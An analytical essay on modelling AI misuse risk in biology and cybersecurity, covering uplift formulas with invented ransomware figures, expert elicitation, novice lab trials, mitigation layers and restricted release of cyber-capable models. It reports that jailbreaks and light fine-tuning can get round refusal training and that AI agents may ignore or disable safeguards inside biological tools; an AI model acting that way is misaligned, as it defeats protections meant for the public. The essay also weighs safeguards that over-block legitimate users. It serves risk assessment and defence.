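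The schema has limits that its developers mostly acknowledge. It covers only bacteria. To their knowledge, nobody who builds such benchmarks has ever planned or carried out a biological attack, so they have to reason from past cases. They also left questions that apply to terrorism in general for other tests. That makes sense for a biological benchmark, but a threat model would have to include those questions because an attacker needs the answers too. In a later paper of the same series, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) reported a pilot in which 15 experts rated one model's answers to prompts from a set of 1,010. The pilot showed that evaluators can use the structure in practice, but it is much harder to establish whether the nine categories match what a real attacker would do.

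### Pathways that run through two systems

A group that examines one AI system at a time can miss a pathway, even if it traces every step correctly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, from July 2026, covers AI agents, which can plan and carry out long tasks, and specialised biological tools, which help scientists with design and analysis. Many of these tools are hard to use because the user has to pick the right one, prepare its inputs, write scripts and interpret technical results.

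Suppose one team tests a general-purpose model and finds that it can't do advanced biological design, and another team tests a design tool and concludes that no novice could operate it. Both reassuring results may be correct, but neither team has tested whether an agent could operate the tool for the novice. Such an agent could provide the expertise the novice lacks without knowing any new biology.

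The Forum's brief separates this lowering of barriers for non-experts from a second danger, that agents and tools together might let experts create worse threats than they otherwise could. The two dangers belong in separate pathways, for the reasons given above. The evidence for the first is more developed. The Forum cites a RAND assessment from June 2026 in which agents could already perform initial tasks of choosing and operating several biological tools. Another RAND study, from July, suggested that agents may ignore or disable safeguards inside a tool, so a group shouldn't count such a safeguard as a defence merely because it stops a human user. Much of the remaining evidence comes from conversations with experts, and the Forum calls its conclusions preliminary.

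The violet-teaming groups found that biological AI tools slow an attack plan down. That finding might no longer hold if an AI agent took over the awkward work, and the groups would then need to trace the pathway again.

Several commentators on the NIST drafts had objected to boundaries of this kind. Schuett and colleagues wanted at least parts of the guide to apply to biological design tools, which can fall outside its definition. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found the second draft still too focused on language models, and asked for tests of whether general-purpose models help people misuse biological ones. The draft only briefly mentions specialised biological models, as tools an evaluator might connect. In *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the Center for Data Innovation (2024) asked AISI to consider networks of agents, where misuse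 of one could spread to others. The Forum's brief makes these objections look well founded.

Other critics thought the guide already asked for too much. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) wanted NIST to admit how limited the methods for measuring misuse risk are, and to label practices "aspirational" where it had no technical guidance. Schuett and colleagues also asked for advice on how to produce the risk estimates the first draft called for. In the second draft, NIST gives more advice but concedes that good practice in assessing cyber misuse is still at an early stage. Labelling practices "aspirational" would do no harm, provided that developers didn't treat the label as permission to skip the threat profile, which takes far less measurement than the risk estimates.

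### Common errors

Touzet and colleagues warn against treating a capability as the harm, and their warning applies to low test scores as well as high ones. Ackerman and colleagues imagine a model that fails three quarters of the questions in a test but answers the rest correctly, and those answers together explain how to complete one dangerous task. Scoring each task separately would reveal this problem, which the total score would hide.

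The steps that involve no science are also easy to overlook. In the bacterial schema, 40 of the 117 tasks fall under deciding on a weapon, selecting a target, enhancing the attack or operational security. These steps affect the laboratory work, since different methods of production call for different precautions against discovery. Ackerman and colleagues say they found in earlier experiments that leading models could give a good deal of operational help, but they can't publish the details, so outsiders can't verify this.

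Defences also change over time, which is easy to overlook. The Institute tells developers to consider how a model might get past existing defences and how those defences might change in response. The Forum reports, for example, that upgraded tools for screening synthetic DNA orders now catch some dangerous sequences that AI has rewritten. Ignoring such upgrades would overstate the risk, but attackers adapt too, so treating the upgrades as permanent would understate it. The group can guard against both errors by recording, beside each step, which defences it assumed and when it last checked them.

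## Estimating how much AI adds to the risk

A threat model can show that an AI system helps at two steps of an attack without showing whether that help adds much to the risk. To find out, a regulator needs to know how often people attempt the attack, how often they succeed, how much harm a successful attack does, and how each figure changes when attackers have AI.

### The formula and an invented example

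Risk modellers usually multiply these figures together:

*expected yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor × success rate of step 1 × success rate of step 2 × … × harm per success*

They work out the total for the baseline and again with the AI system, and the difference is the uplift, expressed as harm.

Take gangs that break into companies' computers, lock the files and demand money. Every figure in this example is invented.

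| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 20 | 25 | 1.25 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 10 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Step 1: get into the network | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Step 2: reach the important systems | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Step 3: lock the files before anyone reacts | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Loss per success | $2m | $2m | 1 |
| Expected yearly harm | $40m | $108m | 2.7 |

Without AI, the gangs make 200 attempts a year and 10% succeed, so 20 companies lose $2m each. With AI, they make 375 attempts and 14.4% succeed, so 54 companies lose $2m each. AI therefore adds $68m a year in losses.

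A regulator who tested only the AI system's hacking skill would miss the larger part of this increase. Better success rates multiply the harm by 1.44, while the extra gangs and attempts together multiply it by almost 1.9.

The result is an average, and very different dangers can have the same average. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing $40 billion also averages $40 million a year, but a government would not treat it like 20 ordinary extortion cases. For rare disasters, the probability that the harm will exceed a given amount is more useful.

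### Building the estimate

The approach comes from nuclear safety. According to Jackson and colleagues, the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale attempt to estimate the chance of a catastrophe by splitting it into smaller events and giving each a probability. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) adapted the approach to AI in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They developed the method at SaferAI, the risk modeller in the EU's consortium on weapons threats. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. SaferAI's researchers worked on that paper with specialists from Cisco, RAND and several universities and research institutes.

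The modellers first chose scenarios, each combining an actor, a target and a type of attack. They placed actors on RAND's scale, which runs from OC1, an amateur, to OC5, the top cyber unit of a leading state. Of the 560 possible combinations, they dropped those that were unrealistic, historically rare or nearly identical to others, and those in which they expected AI to make little difference.

They then divide each attack into steps, named using MITRE ATT&CK, and keep a step only if failure there would end the attack. How finely to divide is a matter of judgement. A narrow step is easier to match with a test of AI ability, but if each expert imagines a different way of carrying it out, their combined answers may not describe any attack that could happen. With a broader step, such as getting into a network by any method, experts can allow for methods that nobody listed.

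The baseline comes from police and government reports, security companies' surveys and past cases, mostly from before criminals widely used AI. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, Murray and colleagues assumed 10 gangs of about ten people, 200 attempts per gang per year, a 6.4% chance of success and a loss of about $0.8m per successful attack, which gives a total of about $102m a year. The $0.8m combines $650,000 for recovery with $165,000 for the ransom, because roughly 30% of victims pay and the average payment is about $550,000. As a check, they calculated that the gangs would earn about $210,000 per member before costs. This is believable, but the check can catch only large errors and would not reveal the mistake if the true total were $60m.

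To find evidence of what AI changes, the team considered two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and kept two. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The team ranked each benchmark's tasks by difficulty so that they could measure an AI system's ability by the hardest task it can reliably solve.

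Experts then use that measure to estimate the terms of the formula. For example, they might estimate a gang's chance of getting into a small company's network if the gang's AI system could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty but usually failed at harder ones. They follow a two-round procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first works alone and gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss their reasons and estimate again, still privately. Working alone first stops the most confident speaker from setting everyone's starting point.

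The last step combines the answers while keeping their uncertainty. For each probability, the modellers fit a Beta distribution, a flexible curve covering values from 0 to 1, to an expert's best guess and range. For quantities such as the number of gangs, they use a stretched version called PERT. Its average is (a + 4m + b) / 6, where a is the lowest value, m the most likely and b the highest. If the loss in the invented example ranged from $1m to $6m and was most likely $2m, the average would be $2.5m and the baseline would rise from $40m to $50m. Multiplying best guesses would leave out the extra $10m, because people tend to give the most likely value, which is lower than the average when the worst cases are very bad.

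A Monte Carlo simulation then repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each run picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, multiplies the values and records the result. Together, the results show how likely the experts think each level of harm is. Because each run uses only one expert, it never combines one expert's optimism about defences with another's pessimism about attackers.

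### What the nine cyber models found

The nine scenarios cover phishing by amateurs, data theft, the sale of stolen logins, attacks that overload websites, ransomware against small and large companies, sabotage of small and large electricity networks, and espionage by a state. Murray and colleagues compared attackers with no AI, with the best AI of October 2025, and with a future system that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

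In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of 2025 raised expected harm above the baseline. This count is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general, since the team had already excluded scenarios in which it expected no real effect. Expected harm rose most for amateur phishing, because AI can write personalised emails and gather information about their recipients. The estimates rose substantially again with the future system. The models released since October 2025 probably put today's attackers somewhere above the middle level.

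Estimated harm fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. This could be a real effect, since an unreliable tool may slow down or mislead skilled attackers. But the researchers also identified a statistical cause: the language models that supplied these estimates often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which cut off the worst cases and lowered the average even where AI had changed nothing. It would therefore be unwise to conclude that AI makes spies less dangerous.

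Neither the weakest nor the strongest attackers consistently gained most from AI, so the results don't support regulating it as though it mainly helped one class of attacker. The team also calculated how much each of the four main factors contributed to the change. By the same calculation, extra attempts account for about 41% of the uplift in the invented example, better success rates for 37% and extra gangs for 22%. In the nine cyber models, the largest factor varied by scenario but was never attempts per actor. The attack steps AI most often helped with were getting into a network, running malicious software and doing the final damage.

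The paired scenarios tested whether AI lets attackers move up to larger targets. For ransomware, it mostly did not. The number of gangs attacking small companies grew, but the number attacking large ones barely changed. The results for electricity networks were mixed.

All nine models assume that attackers can get around any safeguards on the AI system and that defenders don't respond with new measures. Both assumptions raise the estimates. The team calls its results illustrative and rightly advises against using the exact figures for decisions, given where most of them come from.

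### How far to trust the inputs

Human experts estimated the uplift for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small companies. The team invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed. The ransomware model has ten factors, each to be estimated at five levels of AI ability, so a full round required 50 best guesses from each expert, with ranges and reasons. Murray and colleagues say a single model can take up to a month of part-time work from experts who are already hard to find.

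The experts agreed fairly well on probabilities but much less on quantities, such as the number of gangs, and they diverged further as the imagined AI system became more capable. Some made obvious mistakes. One gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every level of ability. The team also tested whether experts who disagreed with the group gave wider ranges, as one might expect if they knew their view was unusual. Some did, but others hardly widened theirs. A sample of nine is enough to show where specialists disagree, though it can't establish who is right.

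The team used superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, to run the discussion and question the experts' reasoning. Superforecasters can notice when someone has ignored the baseline or given a range that is far too narrow, but they usually can't tell whether a small company's backups would survive an attack. They therefore work better alongside specialists than in place of them.

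For the other eight scenarios, the team asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five invented cybersecurity experts, which is cheap enough to repeat thousands of times. On the one scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the formula multiplies all the estimates together, the increase in total risk calculated from the human experts' estimates was sometimes more than ten times as large as that from the simulated experts'. The uplift estimates for the other eight scenarios may therefore be far too low.

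The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, but that could easily be because one system wrote all the answers, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. They sometimes predicted less uplift from a more capable AI system, which makes no sense under the team's definitions, and a second round did not improve their estimates. Simulated experts may be useful for finding the factors that human experts should study, but a regulator shouldn't base a legal threshold on their estimates yet.

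Anyone can run the same benchmark on each new AI system, but the tasks may not resemble the crime. For example, several of the scenarios depend on deceiving employees, which neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests. Experts therefore had to use an AI system's skill with software to guess how well it would write a fraudulent email. A poorly run test may also understate what a system can do. Murray and colleagues point out that this mistake would lower the estimates in every model, so adding more models would not correct it.

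Records of real incidents are the best source for the baseline, but they are far from complete because criminals seldom publicise their failures and companies often hide attacks to protect their reputations. Surveys also conflict. One source put the share of ransomware victims who pay at 56%, while the team used 30%. Incident records are even less useful for measuring uplift, because AI systems and the number of attacks are changing at the same time, and it is hard to tell how much of the change in attacks is due to AI.

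The most direct evidence comes from uplift studies, in which one group attempts a task with AI and a similar group attempts it without. These studies are expensive and can test only AI systems that already exist, and researchers can't recruit a state's best hackers to take part. Most estimates will therefore continue to depend on expert judgement, and the ranges experts give deserve as much attention as their best guesses.

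### When the steps depend on one another

Multiplying the steps' average success rates gives the right answer only if success at each step is independent of success at the others. In practice it usually isn't. For example, a company with weak perimeter security has often neglected its internal security too.

Suppose half of the companies in the invented example have weak defences and half have strong ones. The three steps succeed at rates of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8 against the weak companies, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2 against the strong ones. The averages are still 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, and their product is still 10%. But all three steps succeed 44.8% of the time against weak companies and 0.4% of the time against strong ones, or 22.6% overall. Expected harm without AI is therefore about $90m a year, more than double the estimate from multiplying the averages.

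The correct rule is to multiply conditional probabilities:

*P(all three steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2)*

Most companies the gangs have already entered are weak, so the second figure is 0.58, not 0.4. Murray and colleagues therefore ask experts to estimate each step on the assumption that the previous one succeeded. This is enough if success at one step implies success at all the earlier ones. But real attackers may repeat or reorder steps, and the experts then have to allow for all the possibilities in their heads.

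The other factors are linked as well. If attacks succeed more often, crime pays better and more gangs take it up. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they do not measure this link. The estimate can also be too high. The invented example assumes that the five gangs that join because of AI succeed as often as the original 20. If they succeed only half as often, the total with AI is about $97m, not $108m.

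Asking experts about every link would be impractical. The ransomware model has ten factors, which form 45 pairs. At five levels of AI ability, that would mean 225 more questions for each expert, and some links involve three or more factors. Modellers can draw the main dependencies in a diagram called a Bayesian network, which both SaferAI papers use in simplified form. It takes less work to look for one shared cause, such as the quality of a company's defences, and make separate estimates for weakly and strongly defended targets.

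Assuming that the factors are independent also makes the final range too narrow. If a simulation draws each factor separately, low values for some will often partly cancel out high values for others. But an expert who underestimates AI at one step will probably underestimate it at the others. If all three step rates are 10% too low, the true success rate is a third higher than the estimate. A regulator who sees a narrow range should ask whether the modellers allowed for such errors.

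### Testing an assumption about biology

Biological attacks are too rare to provide a baseline like the one for ransomware, so each assumption about them matters more. A common assumption is that language models raise the risk by giving novices access to expert knowledge. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) questioned whether the evidence supported it.

In four studies, researchers asked people to plan a biological attack with the help of a language model. The earliest reported that such models could make dangerous knowledge widely available, but it had no comparison group using only the internet. RAND included one in a study of 45 people, and OpenAI in a study of 100. Neither found a statistically significant advantage from the language model. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" without enough detail for outsiders to judge it. All four studies concerned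 information and planning, and none tested whether anyone could do the laboratory work.

Peppin and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time posed no immediate risk, and called for analysis of the whole chain from intention to release, since information is only one of the things an attacker needs. (Several of the researchers worked for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral AI, although most came from universities and research institutes.)

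The call for whole-chain analysis is sound, but the formula shows that the argument about later steps is weaker than it seems. If AI raises the success rate of one step from 0.2 to 0.8, the whole attack becomes four times as likely, however hard the other steps are. The hard steps keep the starting probability low, so it might rise from one in a million to four in a million. Whether that increase is tolerable depends on how many people try and how many would die if one succeeded. The argument would be stronger if people who got through one step with AI's help then failed at later steps where it couldn't help them, which an experiment can test.

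*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of this question. Earlier experiments with hands-on laboratory work were short or had ten participants or fewer. In this trial, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with language models and some without. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% of the others. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they learned who was in which group, so they could not choose the most striking comparison afterwards.

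This result counts against the assumption that access to a language model is enough to make a novice a competent laboratory worker. It also counts against inferring laboratory success directly from benchmark scores. The best language models already outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, so a modeller who had used those scores to set the success rate of the laboratory steps would probably have set it too high.

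The trial does not show that the uplift is zero. With about 76 people in each group, the two percentages correspond to roughly four people and five. A trial of that size would probably not detect even a true doubling of the completion rate. Completing every task is also a strict measure, and AI could have helped with some tasks without raising the completion rate. Trained biologists might benefit in ways that novices can't, and the trial did not cover the parts of an attack that happen outside the laboratory.

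The trial also used language models from mid-2025, and newer ones are more capable. AI agents that can operate biological tools for a novice may help in ways that a chatbot's advice did not. For a risk model, the trial supports a low estimate of uplift only at one group of steps, for novices using mid-2025 AI. Applying this estimate to the systems of late 2026 is a new assumption that needs its own trial.

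## Choosing mitigations from the threat model

A risk estimate shows how large a problem is, but a regulator still has to decide where to intervene. In the invented extortion example, gangs with AI cost companies $108m a year, and halving any one factor in the formula would halve that loss. The regulator therefore needs to know which factor somebody can lower at an acceptable cost without the gangs finding a way around the measure.

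### Finding the bottleneck

The natural first target is the step where attackers most often fail. With AI, the gangs succeed 60% of the time at getting into the network, 40% of the time at reaching the important systems, and 60% of the time at locking the files. A defence that cut the 40% rate to 30% would prevent a quarter of the successful attacks, while cutting either of the 60% rates to 50% would prevent only a sixth.

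A hard step is a bottleneck only if attackers can't avoid it. In Schneier's example, an employer made one member of staff too expensive to bribe, so the thief's best option became hiring thugs. Before choosing a step, the group should list the other ways an attacker could get the same result and check how many of them require that step.

The group also has to ask who controls the step. AI made no difference to the gangs' chance of reaching the important systems, so an AI developer can do little about that step. The companies can do a good deal, for instance by dividing their networks so that a break-in at one point doesn't open everything else. That defence works against every gang, whichever AI system it uses, if any. Murray and colleagues include this in their method by having experts consider which defences at each step stay effective however capable AI becomes.

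The table compares a safeguard in the AI system with a defence at the companies. The safeguard returns the numbers of gangs and attempts to their old levels, though the remaining gangs still use AI to help with their break-ins. The defence halves the success rate of the second step.

| | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Expected yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 375 | 14.4% | $108m |
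| Safeguard in the AI system | 200 | 14.4% | $57.6m |
| Defence at the second step | 375 | 7.2% | $54m |
| Both | 200 | 7.2% | $28.8m |

The defence reduces the harm slightly more than the safeguard does, although it acts on a step where AI contributes nothing. Together they bring the harm below the $40m that the gangs caused before they had AI. A regulator who aimed only to cancel AI's contribution would have no reason to look for the defence.

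Separately, the safeguard saves $50.4m and the defence $54m, but together they save only $79.2m, because each leaves less harm for the other to prevent. If the safeguard cost society $30m a year, it would be worth having on its own, but not once the defence was in place, because it would then save only $25.2m.

In the forum post *Thoughts on Governing Catastrophic AI Misuse Risk*, Ben_N (2026) argues for guarding the physical steps of a biological attack first, because that protection depends much less on how capable AI becomes or whether its safeguards hold. Ben_N concedes that this works only while the attack needs visible inputs, such as special equipment, and takes long enough for the authorities to respond. Both conditions seem to hold for biological attacks today, but they hold less well for cyberattacks, which need few physical materials and can be over in minutes.

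### The layers of mitigation

Mitigations can act on a model's training data, on the model itself, on access to it and monitoring of its use, or on society at large. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) sets out mitigations for biological misuse at each of these layers, along with their weaknesses.

At the first layer, developers filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. But the same knowledge about pathogens also helps people develop vaccines. A model may also infer the removed material by combining harmless facts.

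Developers can also train a model to decline harmful requests, and every member company of the Forum includes this refusal training in its safety framework. It changes the model's behaviour without removing its abilities. Users can sometimes get round it with a jailbreak, a prompt worded to bypass the refusals, and further training on a small amount of data can undo it. Developers have tried "unlearning", which aims to delete particular knowledge after training, but people can often recover that knowledge with modest effort.

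The access and monitoring layer covers who may use the model and what they do with it. Developers run classifiers on questions and answers, and they watch accounts for suspicious patterns over time because a classifier may miss a harmful project that a user has divided into innocent-looking questions. They can also release a model in stages or check users' identities. Identity checks deter some people, but they intrude on privacy, and a criminal may pass them with stolen documents.

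Measures in society at large do not depend on how the model behaves. They include vetting people who work with dangerous pathogens, export controls on equipment, and oversight of automated laboratories that customers can hire remotely. The measure that comes up most often is synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA or RNA to order compare each order with databases of dangerous sequences and check that the customer is legitimate. Screening happens before a design on a computer becomes a physical substance, so it applies whether the customer got the design from a chatbot, a specialised tool or a textbook.

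In July 2025, the Forum noted that no law required screening and that some suppliers didn't do it. A single supplier that doesn't screen weakens the bottleneck, since a customer refused elsewhere can order there. Harvard's Belfer Center recommends making screening universal for orders longer than 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), with customer verification and mandatory reports when a customer fails the check. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, identifies synthesis and the safeguards in AI models as the two critical points for action.

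The Forum recommends combining layers, provided they fail for different reasons. Suppose two safeguards each let through one harmful request in ten. If their failures are unrelated, only one request in a hundred gets past both. If the same jailbreak defeats both, one in ten still gets through, so the second safeguard adds nothing. Refusal training and a classifier built on a similar language model might well share a weakness, whereas a jailbreak has no effect on a DNA company's customer checks.

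### What experts expect from biological safeguards

Nobody can measure how much these layers reduce the risk of a man-made epidemic, so the best available figures are forecasts. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records in geopolitical tournaments. Of the experts, 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest knew one of the two. The Forecasting Research Institute, which produced the study, describes it as the largest of its kind.

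The participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%. The participants then considered thirteen scenarios in which language models had reached some new level of ability. The median rose to about 1.5% in several of these, including one in which AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of troubleshooting failed experiments. The generalists' answers were similar.

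To test mitigations, the researchers described a world in which AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. When the researchers added safeguards on AI models and a legal duty on synthesis companies to screen both customers and orders, the forecast fell to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the increase over the baseline. The same measures also brought the forecast close to the baseline in a milder scenario, where AI had enabled a tenth of non-experts.

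The result supports acting at two layers at once, since the 0.4% assumes both measures. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the safeguards on AI included a requirement to keep the weights of frontier models closed, as well as protection against jailbreaks. A government that required screening and better refusals but allowed the release of such weights therefore couldn't rely on the experts' forecast of 0.4%.

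The median expert in the study expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030. When the researchers and SecureBio ran the comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. AI had probably also reached a second milestone, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats.

The experts' estimate of 1.5% a year is not a reliable measure of the current risk. They gave it when they thought the milestone was years away, and some may have treated its early arrival as a sign that AI was advancing quickly in every respect. A test of written troubleshooting may also be a poor guide to what novices can do in a laboratory, as the randomised trial with 153 novices suggested.

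*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a further test of the forecasters, based on that trial. Before the results were known, 77 superforecasters and specialists predicted how many novices with language models would complete the core tasks. The median prediction was 27% overall and 40% among virologists, but the result was 5.2%. Specialists had underestimated AI's performance on the written test, but they overestimated how much it would help beginners in the lab. Three months later, 65 of the participants answered again, knowing the result, and their median estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

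The medians also hide large disagreements. In the first round of that survey, a quarter of participants put the risk at 0.005% or lower and another quarter at 1% or higher, a two-hundredfold gap. The survey counted accidental leaks as human-caused, so the baseline includes some risk that isn't misuse and that safeguards against malicious users wouldn't reduce. The forecasts are much more useful for comparing mitigations than for deciding how much a government should spend, because a participant who greatly overestimates the baseline may still judge sensibly whether screening would halve it.

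### Which biological capabilities to examine first

Evaluators can't test every AI model for every way it might contribute to a biological accident or attack. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues propose ranking capabilities by the harm they could lead to. They focus mainly on models trained on biological data, such as genetic sequences. Evaluators can't question these models the way they question a chatbot.

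For decades, scientists and officials have debated which experiments are dangerous enough to need special oversight. The highest category in a 2024 US policy covers work that could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic. Pannu and colleagues took their categories of risky research from this tradition and listed a matching AI capability for each. They propose testing first for capabilities that could help create something transmissible that could cause a pandemic in people or a similar outbreak in animals or plants, rather than a toxin, which can kill many people but doesn't spread between them. When they wrote, only one of the capabilities on their list had been fully realised and validated.

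They also argue against organising the tests around lists of named pathogens. A list is easy to follow, but it can give false reassurance, because biologists now combine parts of different organisms and an AI model may help to produce something that is on no list. Lists remain useful for controlling physical organisms, for instance at a border.

The ranking departs from ordinary laboratory safety, which pays more attention to smaller, more frequent accidents. Pannu and colleagues acknowledge this and justify it by the scale of harm a pandemic could cause. In terms of the risk formula, they rank by harm per success and leave out the probabilities. This is reasonable for allocating scarce testing time, because an evaluator can judge whether a capability concerns something transmissible long before anybody can estimate how many people would try to misuse it. It is a weaker basis for choosing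 mitigations, because a capability at the top of the list may help with a step that attackers rarely get stuck on.

Pannu and colleagues question threat modelling itself. They want evaluations to assess capabilities rather than specific threat scenarios, and cite an earlier panel of the US National Academies that thought it futile to predict exactly how terrorists or hostile states would misuse biology. The panel was probably right about exact predictions. But a regulator who finds a dangerous capability still has to choose between withholding the model, checking its users and guarding a laboratory supply, and that choice depends on what an attacker would need next. Regulators can rank capabilities by their potential consequences to decide which to model first, then use the threat models to decide where to act.

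### Restricted release in 2026

The clearest recent examples of mitigation at the access layer come from cybersecurity. In April 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

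The threat model determines the layer at which to apply a mitigation. A request to find flaws in a program looks much the same from a defender as from an attacker, so a filter that checks only the request will either block both or allow both. The difference lies in who is asking and who owns the program. Anthropic said in June that safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release did not yet exist.

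Restricting access protects people only if defenders use the time it gives them. By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) identified verifying, disclosing and patching them as the new bottleneck. Attackers can still exploit a flaw that defenders have found but not patched. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations to the project, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. It later committed $35m in credits to help maintainers of open-source software, with patching among the main purposes, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

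In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" cyber level of its own safety framework. It planned to release the model broadly but limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reported that these testers include the US government and operators of critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

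This approach lets ordinary customers use the model for everything else, but it depends on the safeguards in the public version. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its jailbreak tests, against 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about six times in ten. This calculation is only illustrative, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI also uses classifiers and treats suspicious accounts more strictly. But it shows why refusals need to be backed by monitoring that can detect failed attempts before one succeeds.

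Both companies have kept to restricted release since then. In October, Anthropic divided its programme for security professionals into three tiers of access. On 5 November, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model for finding and fixing flaws, for a small number of approved customers (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). In *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic cites biology as well as cybersecurity as its reason for limiting that model to vetted organisations.

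### The cost to legitimate users

When attackers are rare, a safeguard can block many more harmless users than attackers. Suppose that out of a million questions about biology, 100 come from people planning harm. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful questions and wrongly flags 1% of the others would block 95 harmful questions and about 10,000 harmless ones. Even if it wrongly flagged only 0.1%, it would still block about ten harmless questions for each harmful one. These figures are invented, but the same problem affects any safeguard that looks for rare behaviour among many users.

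OpenAI warned that Astra's checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. An Anthropic manager told Axios, for *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), that the company was being deliberately conservative with its public model Fable 5, even though this hindered some legitimate security work. In biology, mitigations may affect people developing vaccines or hardier crops, so EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), a white paper from a consortium of engineering biologists, calls for mitigations in proportion to the risk. A threat model can help by identifying the few steps that matter for misuse, so that a developer can refuse help with those and answer other questions.

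Vetting legitimate users is the obvious remedy, but it lets the developer choose who gets access. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A large bank can lobby more easily than a small hospital. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need the most advanced cyber tools, but its programme had reached about 200 organisations by June.

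The power to decide who gets access also affects other countries. Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, pointed out that the first partners were a select group of US companies. According to Farrell, the UK's approach relies entirely on developers' goodwill, whereas the EU's AI Act gives its regulators some legal power over such a model even before release, if the developer plans to offer it in the EU. The June expansion made the group less American by adding organisations in more than 15 countries. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly got access too (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026). But Anthropic still decided who joined. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce the unfairness without giving attackers anything useful.

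Ben_N warns that if access stays concentrated, with companies using their strongest models internally while the public gets weaker ones, society will also have less warning of what is coming and less time to adapt. Wider access helps more defenders, but each approved customer adds a little risk, because a criminal might take over the customer's account or an employee might misuse it.

### When attackers go elsewhere

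Displacement happens when a mitigation moves attackers to another tool or route instead of stopping them. In the extortion example, the safeguard was supposed to remove all 175 of the attempts that AI had added. If half of these continue because the gangs switch to another model, the average is 287.5 attempts a year, and the expected harm is $82.8m instead of $57.6m. The safeguard then saves $25.2m, half as much as it would without displacement, even though it works as designed on the model it protects.

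The amount of displacement depends mainly on which other models attackers can use. When no other model can do the work, restricting the best one may stop most attackers. As other developers catch up, more attackers can switch. Anthropic predicted in June 2026 that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. Attackers may also switch to models from careful competitors if those models have looser restrictions. Farrell noted that within weeks of the Mythos announcement, OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model of similar ability with much looser restrictions.

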